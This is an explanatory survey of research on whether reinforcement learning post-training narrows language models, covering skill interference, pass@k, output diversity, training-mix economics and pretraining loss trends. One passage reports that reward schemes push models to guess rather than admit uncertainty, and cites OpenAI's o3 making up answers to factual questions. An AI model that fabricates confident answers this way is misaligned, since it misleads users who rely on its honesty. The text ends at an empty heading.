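Nvidia's next model shows that whether training on one skill harms another depends on the reward model and on which tasks are trained together. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, trained the model to follow instructions before training it on human preferences, because with a newer reward model the preference stage barely affected its ability to follow exact instructions. They also trained it on science questions, tool use and structured output together, and saw no losses on their benchmarks. But mixing other subjects into the long-document training hurt unrelated skills, so they kept that stage separate.

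Careful ordering was not enough on its own. Yang and colleagues report that scores still drifted as they added more kinds of task, and that some training with automatic checks shortened the model's reasoning and could weaken its mathematics. They repaired this with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes an answer and an earlier version of itself, chosen for its strength in that subject, acts as the teacher. For each token, the training signal is

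a = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

which is positive if the teacher would have been more likely to write that token. In mathematics, the teacher was the version from before any reinforcement learning. About 30 steps of this training raised the score on the 2025 AIME from 89.9 to 92.0, back to the teacher's level.

The finished model is not narrower overall than Nemotron 3 Nano, which Nvidia built from the same base model with different post-training. It scores higher on nearly every benchmark run on both models, including creative writing, where an AI judge gave it 78.7 and Nemotron 3 Nano 63.2. It scores lower only on translation from English (84.1 against 86.2) and one test of tool use (52.9 against 53.8).

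*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) also reports little interference between RLVR in mathematics, code, science, instruction following and agentic tasks, and found that training on one reasoning-heavy subject improved performance on others. The benefit varies between subjects, however. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) warns that a training schedule may keep choosing a subject because the model is learning it quickly, even though training on it improves little else. A developer who follows the fastest gains could therefore end up with a narrower model than necessary. The paper proposes estimating, during training, how much an update on one subject would also improve the others, and choosing subjects partly on that basis.

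### How much a reward can teach

The philosopher Toby Ord made the information argument for narrowing in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit for a whole attempt of, say, 10,000 tokens, while the same amount of pretraining text could carry about 30,000. Even that one bit is available only when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability s, the reward carries

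H = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

bits on average. This comes to 0.47 bits at a 90% success rate and 0.08 bits at 99%, so making a model highly reliable is especially slow.

Ord supports his hypothesis with the history of game-playing AI. DeepMind hoped that a system trained on one Atari game would learn the next one more easily, but training on one game usually got in the way of another. Its Go program played better than any person but could not play noughts and crosses. Ord expects language models to show a milder version of this, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that users kept finding in GPT-3 and GPT-4.

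The comparison is weakened because those game-playing systems did not start with a language model's broad knowledge. Even a reward that carries little information can have a large effect if it only has to select among abilities a model already has. In Nvidia's mathematics stage, for example, Wang and colleagues found that 8-billion-parameter models typically needed no more than about 500 steps, with 1,024 answers per step. Those half a million pass-or-fail results contain at most 64 kilobytes of information, about as much as the text of a short book chapter. In the model above, that stage raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points and the programming score by 2.2.

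Distillation also avoids part of the limit, because the model receives a training signal for every token. In one comparison, Yang and colleagues raised a creative writing score from 40.6 to 71.0 with 52 steps of distillation, while reinforcement learning on preferences took 160 steps to reach 71.2. But someone has to train the teachers first, and distillation cannot supply a skill that no teacher has.

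Dario Amodei expects varied tasks to make up for this, and the experiments on several subjects give him some support. But they cover perhaps half a dozen subjects, and most of the measured transfer is between closely related ones, such as mathematics and programming. Variety also takes more work in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because someone has to design each kind of task and a way to reward it. If a developer never builds tasks in a subject, progress there depends on transfer. No experiment has compared how much transfer pretraining and reinforcement learning produce with the same computing power.

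Ord's argument is therefore about how much a model gains in untrained areas, and does not imply that it will lose the skills it has. Training can damage a model without teaching it anything, so receiving few bits of information does not mean that the model will change little.

### What remains of the case for specialisation

These results most weaken the version of the specialisation thesis which says that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code must erase other skills. In controlled comparisons, it erased less than supervised fine-tuning did, and some of its benefits spread to other skills. Uneven progress remains plausible, because training with automatic checks helps open-ended work less than it helps mathematics and code. It is also still plausible that skills now spread less widely than they did in pretraining.

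A long run of reinforcement learning may still do harm, despite its advantage over fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning favours a solution close to the original model, but for a hard task even the closest one may be far away. The smallest possible KL(q‖p) for a model that is always right is −ln P, where P is the original model's chance of success. In the worked example, P is 0.4 and the minimum is 0.92. For a task that the model originally solved once in 1,000 attempts, the minimum is 6.9. Frontier developers want models to learn tasks that the models almost always fail at first, so training may have to move them a long way. When Chen and colleagues simulated a target further from anything the model already did, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too.

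Small shifts can also add up over many stages, since each stage starts from the previous model rather than the original. Nvidia trained without a drift penalty in most of its stages, and in the first Nemotron-Cascade model, about 800 steps of preference training were enough to cause the large loss in following exact instructions. For the same stage in the second model, Yang and colleagues restored a small penalty to protect other skills and stopped after about 30 steps. Frontier developers train for far longer and seldom publish whether they use such a penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues say the link between KL divergence and forgetting is untested at that scale.

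## Whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers

A model can keep its average scores through reinforcement learning and still give a narrower range of answers. In mathematics and code, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often reduces the number of problems a model can solve when it gets many attempts at each one, but the result depends on how long training lasts and which problems it uses. In open-ended work, a model's stories or research ideas may start to resemble one another. The loss of variety in prose seems to come mostly from supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

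### One attempt and many attempts

Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After RLVR, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 10%. With fifty attempts, the trained model still solves only the first problem, so it averages 50%, while the base model reaches 1 − 0.9^50, or over 99%. The base model overtakes the trained one at seven attempts.

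The trained model is the better choice for someone who wants a single answer. Fifty attempts are useful only if there is a way to pick out the correct one, such as running a program's tests. But pass@k at a large k gives a rough idea of which problems a model can solve at all, so it can show whether training has taken abilities away.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion on six mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the largest base model led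 by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Tests on code and on problems with diagrams gave similar results.

On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, without teaching it new ones. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, improved results however many attempts the model was given.

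Their own training runs support a weaker conclusion. The table gives the percentage of problems a 7-billion-parameter model solved at different points in one run.

| Training steps | New competition problems, 1 attempt | New competition problems, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
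| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, the trained model and the base model score almost the same when given 256 attempts at each problem. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts, and three did so on the new competition problems. The clear loss came with longer training. Between steps 150 and 450, the model's one-attempt score rose by 16 points on the 2,000 problems it was training on but by only 3 points on new ones.

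### Training for longer

Nvidia researchers reached the opposite conclusion about long training in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a varied set of tasks. On many tasks, the starting model never found a correct answer however often they sampled it, while the trained model succeeded every time. They attribute the improvement to the length of the training and the novelty of the tasks.

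Both results could be right, because the two groups trained on very different material. Yue and colleagues trained repeatedly on a small set of competition problems, while the Nvidia team included puzzles on which the starting model had far more to learn. The Nvidia team also penalised drift from a reference model, which they updated periodically. A drift penalty alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since Yue and colleagues tried one and got a much lower score at 128 attempts.

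Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* how training can add and remove abilities at once. Developers commonly sample eight answers per problem during training. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 answers is correct, is already 1 − (7/8)^256, or practically 1. More training on that problem can barely improve pass@256, but it can still make the model favour the kinds of solution it already produces most often and produce others less.

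In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on about 7,500 mathematics problems, going through the set 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average score on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts. The model solved some problems early in training that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. A few of the gains may be luck, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing all 256.

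An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives stronger evidence. When they trained the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, its score at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They then built a method that gives most weight to such problems. With this method, the model matched or beat the base model at 256 attempts on all four benchmarks, although the only large gain, from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, amounts to three problems. But the model was somewhat less reliable than after ordinary training. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it solved 37.1% in one attempt, compared with 39.6%.

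Longer training can also help by giving rare successes time to appear. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on puzzle games and counted the groups of attempts in which a rare correct action succeeded. After about 35 such groups, the model had an even chance of learning the action. If an action succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and each group has eight attempts, a run needs about 44,000 groups to produce 35 that contain a success. The threshold varies with the training settings, so it can't be applied directly to a frontier model.

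Reinforcement learning achieves nothing if a model never succeeds, because the model has no rewarded attempts to learn from. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) describes physics problems in which a familiar formula no longer applies. For seven types of problem, none of roughly 8,500 attempts per type earned a reward. The researchers then gave the model the correct formula, had it write solutions, and trained it on those solutions with the formula removed from the question, which raised its score by 33 points.

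Changing the training objective may also help. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained with a different objective solved three problems from the 2025 AIME that neither its base model nor a conventionally trained version could solve. Three problems is a small number, but the other two models also assigned low probability to this model's solutions, which suggests that it had learned something new.

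### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves a general version of the two-problem example. In its model, RLVR moves probability among a fixed set of strategies, and a strategy gains probability if it works better than average across all problems. If each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, any gain in one-attempt accuracy must lower the chance of solving at least one problem.

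The proof depends on that condition because, if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, moving probability to it does no harm. The proof also assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it does not apply to a model that learns a new one. This assumption excludes the kind of learning that *ProRL* reports, although Liu presents the result as showing that reinforcement learning cannot widen what a model can solve.

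In real models, reinforcement learning doesn't always lower scores over many attempts. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, tested three successive stages of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on six mathematics benchmarks. Its average score at 64 attempts was 78.1% after supervised fine-tuning, 78.4% after preference training and 82.8% after RLVR. Its one-attempt score rose from 44.7% to 61.3% over the same stages. A Qwen model that went straight from pretraining to RLVR kept its 64-attempt score at about 76%, but it used far fewer different sequences of calculations.

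The effect also depends on the type of task. In *INFUSER* (2026), a trained Qwen3 model stayed ahead of its base model up to 128 attempts on four mathematics benchmarks, but on a test of general reasoning the two were already level at four attempts. The comparison excluded multiple-choice tests, which made it fairer, because a model that guesses often enough will eventually pick the correct option.

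### Lucky guesses

Guessing can also produce correct answers in mathematics. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) found that lucky guesses can greatly inflate pass@k on the 2025 AIME.

Yue and colleagues removed easily guessed AIME problems and read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model had at least one for four of six. Guessing therefore helped both models, with no sign that it helped the base model more, though the sample is tiny. The results on code are more convincing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

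*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@k, which counts a correct answer only if its reasoning is also correct. A later audit, *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), found that using a language model to judge the reasoning affected results for an older Qwen2.5 base model but made almost no difference for newer models. Allowing longer answers changed scores at 64 attempts by more than 50 points. A comparison with a tight length limit may therefore measure how briefly a model reasons as much as what it can solve.

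### Solutions that a model no longer tries

A trained model that stops giving a certain solution may have lost the ability to carry it out, or it may just never start it. Zhou and Li could tell these two cases apart with the number puzzle Countdown, because a program can list every valid solution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on 150 new puzzles.

| Training steps | Correct in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts | Share of valid solutions found in 320 attempts |
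|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The range of solutions grew at first, partly because the base model seldom used the required format, and then shrank by two-thirds. By the end, it was slightly wider than the base model's but much narrower than at step 50.

Training changed how the model started puzzles but left its arithmetic intact, and the model could mostly still complete the solutions it had abandoned. Zhou and Li took 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied only the first number and operation, the final model completed a valid solution 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the model at step 50.

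Asking the model to try a different method raised the share of solutions found only slightly, from 11.1% to 12.5%. Blending some of its later layers with their weights from step 50 raised the share to 15.2%, with no loss of accuracy. Splitting the attempts between the two versions of the model raised it to 21.1%, but accuracy on a single attempt fell from 27.8% to 16.1%.

### Where stories and opinions lose their variety

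Unlike a puzzle, a request for a story has no correct answer to check, so researchers have to measure how much a model's answers differ. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* does this for three versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories and contested questions. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each request and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much variety changed at each post-training stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

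| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | RLVR | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93 |

On average, RLVR caused little of the loss of variety, although in the Instruct version it removed 37% of the base model's variety on school arithmetic. Supervised fine-tuning caused the most, especially in the Think version, whose training examples came from only two teacher models. Preference training had a larger effect in the Instruct version, which still had more variety at that stage.

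In creative writing, the effective number of different stories among the 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Word choice became more varied, so a test that measured only vocabulary would have missed the loss. An AI judge also preferred the stories from the Think and Instruct versions to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety but wrote no better than the base model.

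Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes, and losing those does no harm. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming test, about 60% in mathematics and 83% in following exact instructions. Stories and opinions can't be sorted into correct and incorrect in this way, so it is harder to tell how much of their lost variety is harmful.

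In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) also trace the loss of variety to fine-tuning. They asked Qwen and Llama models with up to 72 billion parameters for stories and compared the characters, places, genres and other features. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. When the researchers fine-tuned models themselves, adding more examples reduced variety further. If the trend with model size continues, frontier models could lose more variety than the small models used in most experiments.

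Fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's range of answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it can increase or reduce a model's variety to bring it closer to that of the target text, depending on the model and the data. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that preference training makes models more conventional, because people who compare answers systematically favour familiar text.

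Conventional answers are a disadvantage when a task calls for unpredictability. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found that post-trained models favoured 7 when asked for a random number and were sometimes almost fully predictable in games such as rock-paper-scissors. Their creative writing favoured pleasantness over originality.

RLVR can narrow ideas severely if a few safe ones always earn a reward. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a model proposed ways to improve the training of a small language model and was rewarded according to how well they worked. Late in training, 119 of 128 proposals were one of two ideas. By contrast, in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), a trained 8-billion-parameter system scored 0.94 for the variety of its research approaches when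 the reward depended only on the finished proposal, and 0.85 when the steps along the way were also rewarded. An untrained model scored 0.74. The trained system also worked through several steps of searching and writing, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

### Restoring variety

Prompting can recover some of the variety in open-ended work. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for several answers along with their probabilities, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for many answers works about as well. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several different stories at once narrowed the gap in variety between instruction-tuned and base models but did not close it.

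*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* concludes that the collapse cannot be fixed after training. Its main evidence is that switching off the Think models' reasoning did not restore variety, but this doesn't show that a prompt asking for different answers would fail. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute a similar conclusion in a well-known 2025 paper, which argued that language models' open-ended answers are strikingly alike. They found that prompting reliably increased measured variety. They also point out that the 2025 paper compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which would be less alike anyway. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison.

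Changing the model itself can increase variety further. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that restoring some layers to their pretrained state increased variety while keeping answers accurate, and that this also worked when combined with prompting. Springer and colleagues trained a model to write a short plan of a text's topic and content before writing the text, and prevented fine-tuning from changing how it chose those plans. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed about 85% of the gap in story variety.

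### An intermediate checkpoint for philosophy

If later training narrows a model's thinking, a version saved partway through might be better for some work. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, a blog post from August 2026, proposes this and suggests three ways heavy RLVR could harm open-ended thought.

The first suggested mechanism is a narrower range of ideas, so that asking the same question many times brings fewer distinct thoughts. The second is a reluctance to admit uncertainty. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero, a model with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average by guessing. The post cites OpenAI's o3, which made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. In philosophy, the same habit might lead a model to give a settled answer to a confused or open question. The third is a decline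 in writing quality that readers may not notice, because the sentences sound precise but convey little. Complaints about recent models' prose fit this suggestion, but the post ranks it as the least important of the three, since a dull essay can still contain sound reasoning.

The evidence for the proposal is indirect. The Countdown model had its widest range of solutions partway through training, but it was also much less accurate then. Olmo 3 had already lost most of its variety in prose before RLVR, so a checkpoint taken just before that stage would not recover much. A fall in measured variety may also mean fewer ways of phrasing the same ideas. The post also acknowledges that research requires a model to sustain a long argument and check its steps, abilities that RLVR probably improves.

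The author had found no evaluation of this sort of work that compared checkpoints with different amounts of each kind of training, but wasn't sure that none existed. The Olmo study compares training stages and includes contested questions, but doesn't test whether the models reason well about philosophy.

A test should start with a single model that has completed supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Researchers would train one copy with RLVR on mathematics and code, saving checkpoints at regular intervals, and another on varied open-ended tasks with the same amount of computing power. They would keep the starting model as a further control and repeat each training run several times. They would also test the checkpoints from before preference training and before fine-tuning to see whether an earlier version is better.

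Each version would answer the same few hundred questions many times, with the same limit on reasoning. Some questions would have a false premise, such as why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent, which he did not do. Others would concern unsettled disputes, such as which moral theory is correct. Philosophers who did not know which version had written an answer would grade its reasoning, its handling of the premise and its treatment of uncertainty. They would also count the distinct ideas among the good answers. An editor could first rewrite all the answers in a similar style so polished prose did not sway the grades.

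The researchers should choose the best checkpoint using half of the questions and confirm the result on the other half. Otherwise a checkpoint could come first by luck, since the best of ten equally good checkpoints will on average score about 1.5 standard errors above their true level. They should also repeat the test, prompting the model for several competing positions and a frank statement of doubt.

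The proposal to stop training early would be right if grades rose and then fell as RLVR continued, and the fall persisted under the better prompt. If the prompt removed the difference, users could keep the final model and change their instructions. If the copy trained on open-ended tasks kept improving while the one trained on mathematics and code declined, the choice of tasks would be the cause, and broadening the range of tasks would be better than stopping early.

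## Training mix and commercial priorities as explanations

A model may code well and write badly simply because its developer spent more on code. On this view, models' capability profiles follow the training mix, meaning the proportions of different data and tasks in training, and reinforcement learning doesn't itself make models narrow. Developers choose that mix with customers in mind. Recent disclosures about training support much of this explanation. They also suggest that one premise of the narrowing claim, that post-training has displaced pretraining, is out of date. That premise described OpenAI fairly well until late 2025, but the company's pretraining has improved quickly since.

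### Interference and opportunity cost

Extra training on code can hurt a model's prose through interference, where learning one skill damages another. It can also leave prose lagging because effort went into code instead.

A new release can be worse than the old one at some skill simply because the developer put training into other skills instead. Suppose a developer puts 40 of 100 units of training into prose, then trains the next model from scratch with 200 units but puts only 30 into prose. The new model may write worse even if its training in code did no harm. Within a single training run, however, a skill can get worse only through interference, because a model's weights change only when it trains on something.

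Phan and colleagues found both interference and an opportunity cost in an experiment on models that handle images. Training on reasoning made the models worse at finding objects, and replaying general tasks to restore that ability reduced the gain in mathematics.

The two explanations predict different results when a developer changes the training, provided that the developer changes only one thing at a time.

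| Change in training | Prediction from opportunity cost | Prediction from interference |
|---|---|---|
| More code, same amount of prose | Prose stays the same | Prose gets worse |
| More prose, same amount of code | Prose improves, code stays the same | Prose improves, code may get worse |
| Twice as much of both | Both improve | Prose improves less, or gets worse |
| More prose, less code, same total | Prose improves, code gets worse | Prose improves, code gets worse |

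The last row describes the obvious way to restore general data, but it can't be used to distinguish between the explanations. A developer would have to pay for the extra prose training in addition to all its other training, then check whether coding performance fell.

If a skill lags mainly because developers spend their training budgets on other skills, growing budgets will fix this for any skill they care about. If the main problem is interference, where training on one skill weakens another, developers also need a way to protect the weaker skill, such as Kernion's proposal to reward readable explanations as well.

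### What developers buy

Reinforcement learning needs tasks, and developers buy many of them as environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model tries a task and receives a score. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) count more than 35 companies selling environments. The report includes many of SemiAnalysis's own estimates because developers rarely publish what they buy.

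Coding environments are in the greatest demand. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers even acquire failed startups just for their private code. Customers want coding models, but code is also unusually easy to turn into tasks. SWE-rebench, a public collection, started from 450,000 proposed changes to open-source programs. Its software kept a change only if at least one of the program's tests failed before it, all the failing tests passed after it, and nothing else broke. That left 21,336 tasks, under 5%, but a language model did most of the setup. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the same kind of source to train V3.2. Essays have no such tests, so nobody can turn good prose into tasks this way. Some of the tilt towards code therefore comes from the supply of checkable tasks and would exist even if customers wanted prose just as much.

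Other fields need more human labour. Doctors, lawyers and finance professionals design tasks, write example solutions and specify how to grade answers. For training in computer use, suppliers build working copies of websites at about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Three hundred would cost about $6 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The main constraint is more likely to be the time of people who can design good tasks than money.

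These purchases have been getting broader. According to Kourabi and Patel, developers want more variety as well as more tasks in each field, and spending on photography, music and design has picked up. Anthropic, which buys from more than a dozen environment companies, still focuses on code but has expanded into computer use and biology. OpenAI collects data from all its programmes and feeds it back into mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, which Kourabi and Patel say improves performance across the board. The company also divides its post-training staff between "vertical" teams and "horizontal" capabilities. One of its researchers discusses this division in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*.

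None of this suggests that developers are deliberately giving up breadth for depth. But when a developer pays for training in more fields, the model does not necessarily improve in fields outside that training.

The market for environments should also make developers' models less alike. Developers all had access to much the same web text for pretraining, but environment companies often sell exclusively to one developer. If purchases largely determined abilities, the general factor should have weakened as this market grew. Zhu's July 2026 snapshot still showed a dominant general factor, perhaps because the largest developers are all buying environments in roughly the same fields.

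### One underlying ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would both produce a strong general factor. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each takes completely different work. Scores still rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers can afford to work on them all.

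AI has looked like each of these worlds at different times. DeepMind's Go program could only play Go, which fitted the contingent world. Early large language models fitted the deep world, because learning to predict ordinary web text was enough for them to outperform programs that specialists had built for particular language tasks.

A table of benchmark scores can't show whether models differ in a single underlying ability or in how much their developers spent on each subject. Suppose one developer spends 10 units on each of coding, law and translation, a second spends 20 on each, and a third spends 40 on each, and that work on one subject never helps another. The biggest spender will come first on all three tests and the smallest will come last. One general factor will explain the differences between the models, just as it would if they had a single underlying ability.

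Epoch AI sees "Claudiness" as weak evidence for the contingent reading, and developers' heavy spending on specialised data as possibly stronger evidence. Even the spending is ambiguous, because training on data bought for one industry might also help in others.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that developers have not trained for, and checking whether the scores follow general capability, as they should if the deep reading is right. But as with robots and ciphers, outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract attention, which would make the contingent reading look more accurate than it is.

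WeirdML V2 comes fairly close to such a test. It asks models to write working machine-learning code within five attempts and without outside tools. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, other measures show faster progress from around the time reasoning models arrived, but an index built from WeirdML V2 fits a single straight line. Epoch AI suggests one possible reason, which is that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on this set-up. If so, some of the gains did not spread even from one kind of programming to another. That would support the contingent reading, though the evidence comes from only one benchmark.

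Training experiments are more informative because they change one thing and measure what else changes. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved a Qwen model's coding, so not every ability needs separate training. But when Nvidia trained a model on human preferences, the model got worse at following exact instructions, so training doesn't simply raise a single general ability. It is therefore more useful to measure how much of an improvement in one field carries over to another.

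The answer matters most if investment slows. Epoch AI points out that in a contingent world, developers have to pay for every improvement on every benchmark. With less money, they would presumably drop the least profitable fields first, and their models would become more uneven. In a deep world, progress would slow in all fields together.

### Specialist models and general ones

If interference were severe, developers would have good reason to sell separate models for separate jobs. Epoch AI says most leading models are meant to do everything, with a few exceptions such as Cursor's Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, and OpenAI's Codex series for software work. Kourabi and Patel explain that Cursor and its competitor Windsurf can post-train competitive models without a large developer's resources because their users generate high-quality data.

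Specialising makes most sense for a small model. It has less capacity, so its skills are more likely to interfere with each other, and a programming tool that responds to every keystroke needs a model small enough to be fast and cheap to run. A large general model could probably learn the same task from the same data without becoming much worse at anything else. The data's owner can therefore either build a specialist model or sell the data to a developer of general models.

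OpenAI's Codex models have been less narrow than their name suggests. GPT-5.3 Codex set a record on Epoch AI's general Capabilities Index in February 2026, scoring 156.2 to GPT-5.2 Pro's 155.1. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily and the index includes coding tests, so the score doesn't prove that Codex was better in general, but it does make it unlikely that concentrating on code had seriously damaged its other abilities. Kourabi and Patel also report that the OpenAI model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was a version of GPT-5.1 Codex Max, trained on large amounts of mathematics and code.

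A month after the Codex record, GPT-5.4 Pro, a general model, scored 158.6 on the index. One would expect this if OpenAI had put its coding work into its general models, but index scores can't show whether it did.

Several developers now combine the two approaches by training specialist models privately and distilling them into one general model, as Lambert describes for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4. Training the specialists separately keeps the subjects from interfering with one another at that stage and lets teams work in parallel. Any interference should then appear in the final model, which would score lower in a subject than the specialist for that subject.

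In Nvidia's second Nemotron-Cascade model, distillation restored mathematics performance to the teacher's level. If this holds for other subjects and larger models, a general model can keep most of its specialists' abilities, and its breadth would then depend mainly on which specialists the developer trained. A developer with ten specialists in mathematics, code and office work, and none in fiction, would still get a lopsided model because its resources had gone to those other subjects.

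### OpenAI's pretraining has sped up

The narrowing claim usually assumes that general pretraining has stalled, which was nearly true of OpenAI for a while. Kourabi and Patel say the company used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. They say Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from larger pretraining runs in the same period. When Gemini 2.5 Pro launched, Google had used less than 5% as much computing power to post-train it as to pretrain it.

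OpenAI has since published a measure of its pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the varied methods of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He therefore proposes tracking how well base models predict text, and hopes that developers will use the measure in shared safety standards.

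The measure is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The average over all the tokens in a text is the loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p_i

where N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.904, or about 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 to about 47%.

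In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed these data for METR, which evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. METR's range for the ratio is roughly four to ten, depending on how the trend is drawn, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

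The sudden change may reflect OpenAI's earlier difficulties more than a new pace. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. This is plausible, and it would mean that the steep fall won't necessarily last. OpenAI would still have much better pretrained models than it had in 2025.

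Measurement problems could also have affected the shape of the curve. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses several in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text to test on, and Toby Ord, who made the information argument for narrowing, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are each harder to predict, so without a correction GPT-4o would look worse than it is. That might explain some of the flat period but not the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokenisation again.

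### What Anthropic's figures add

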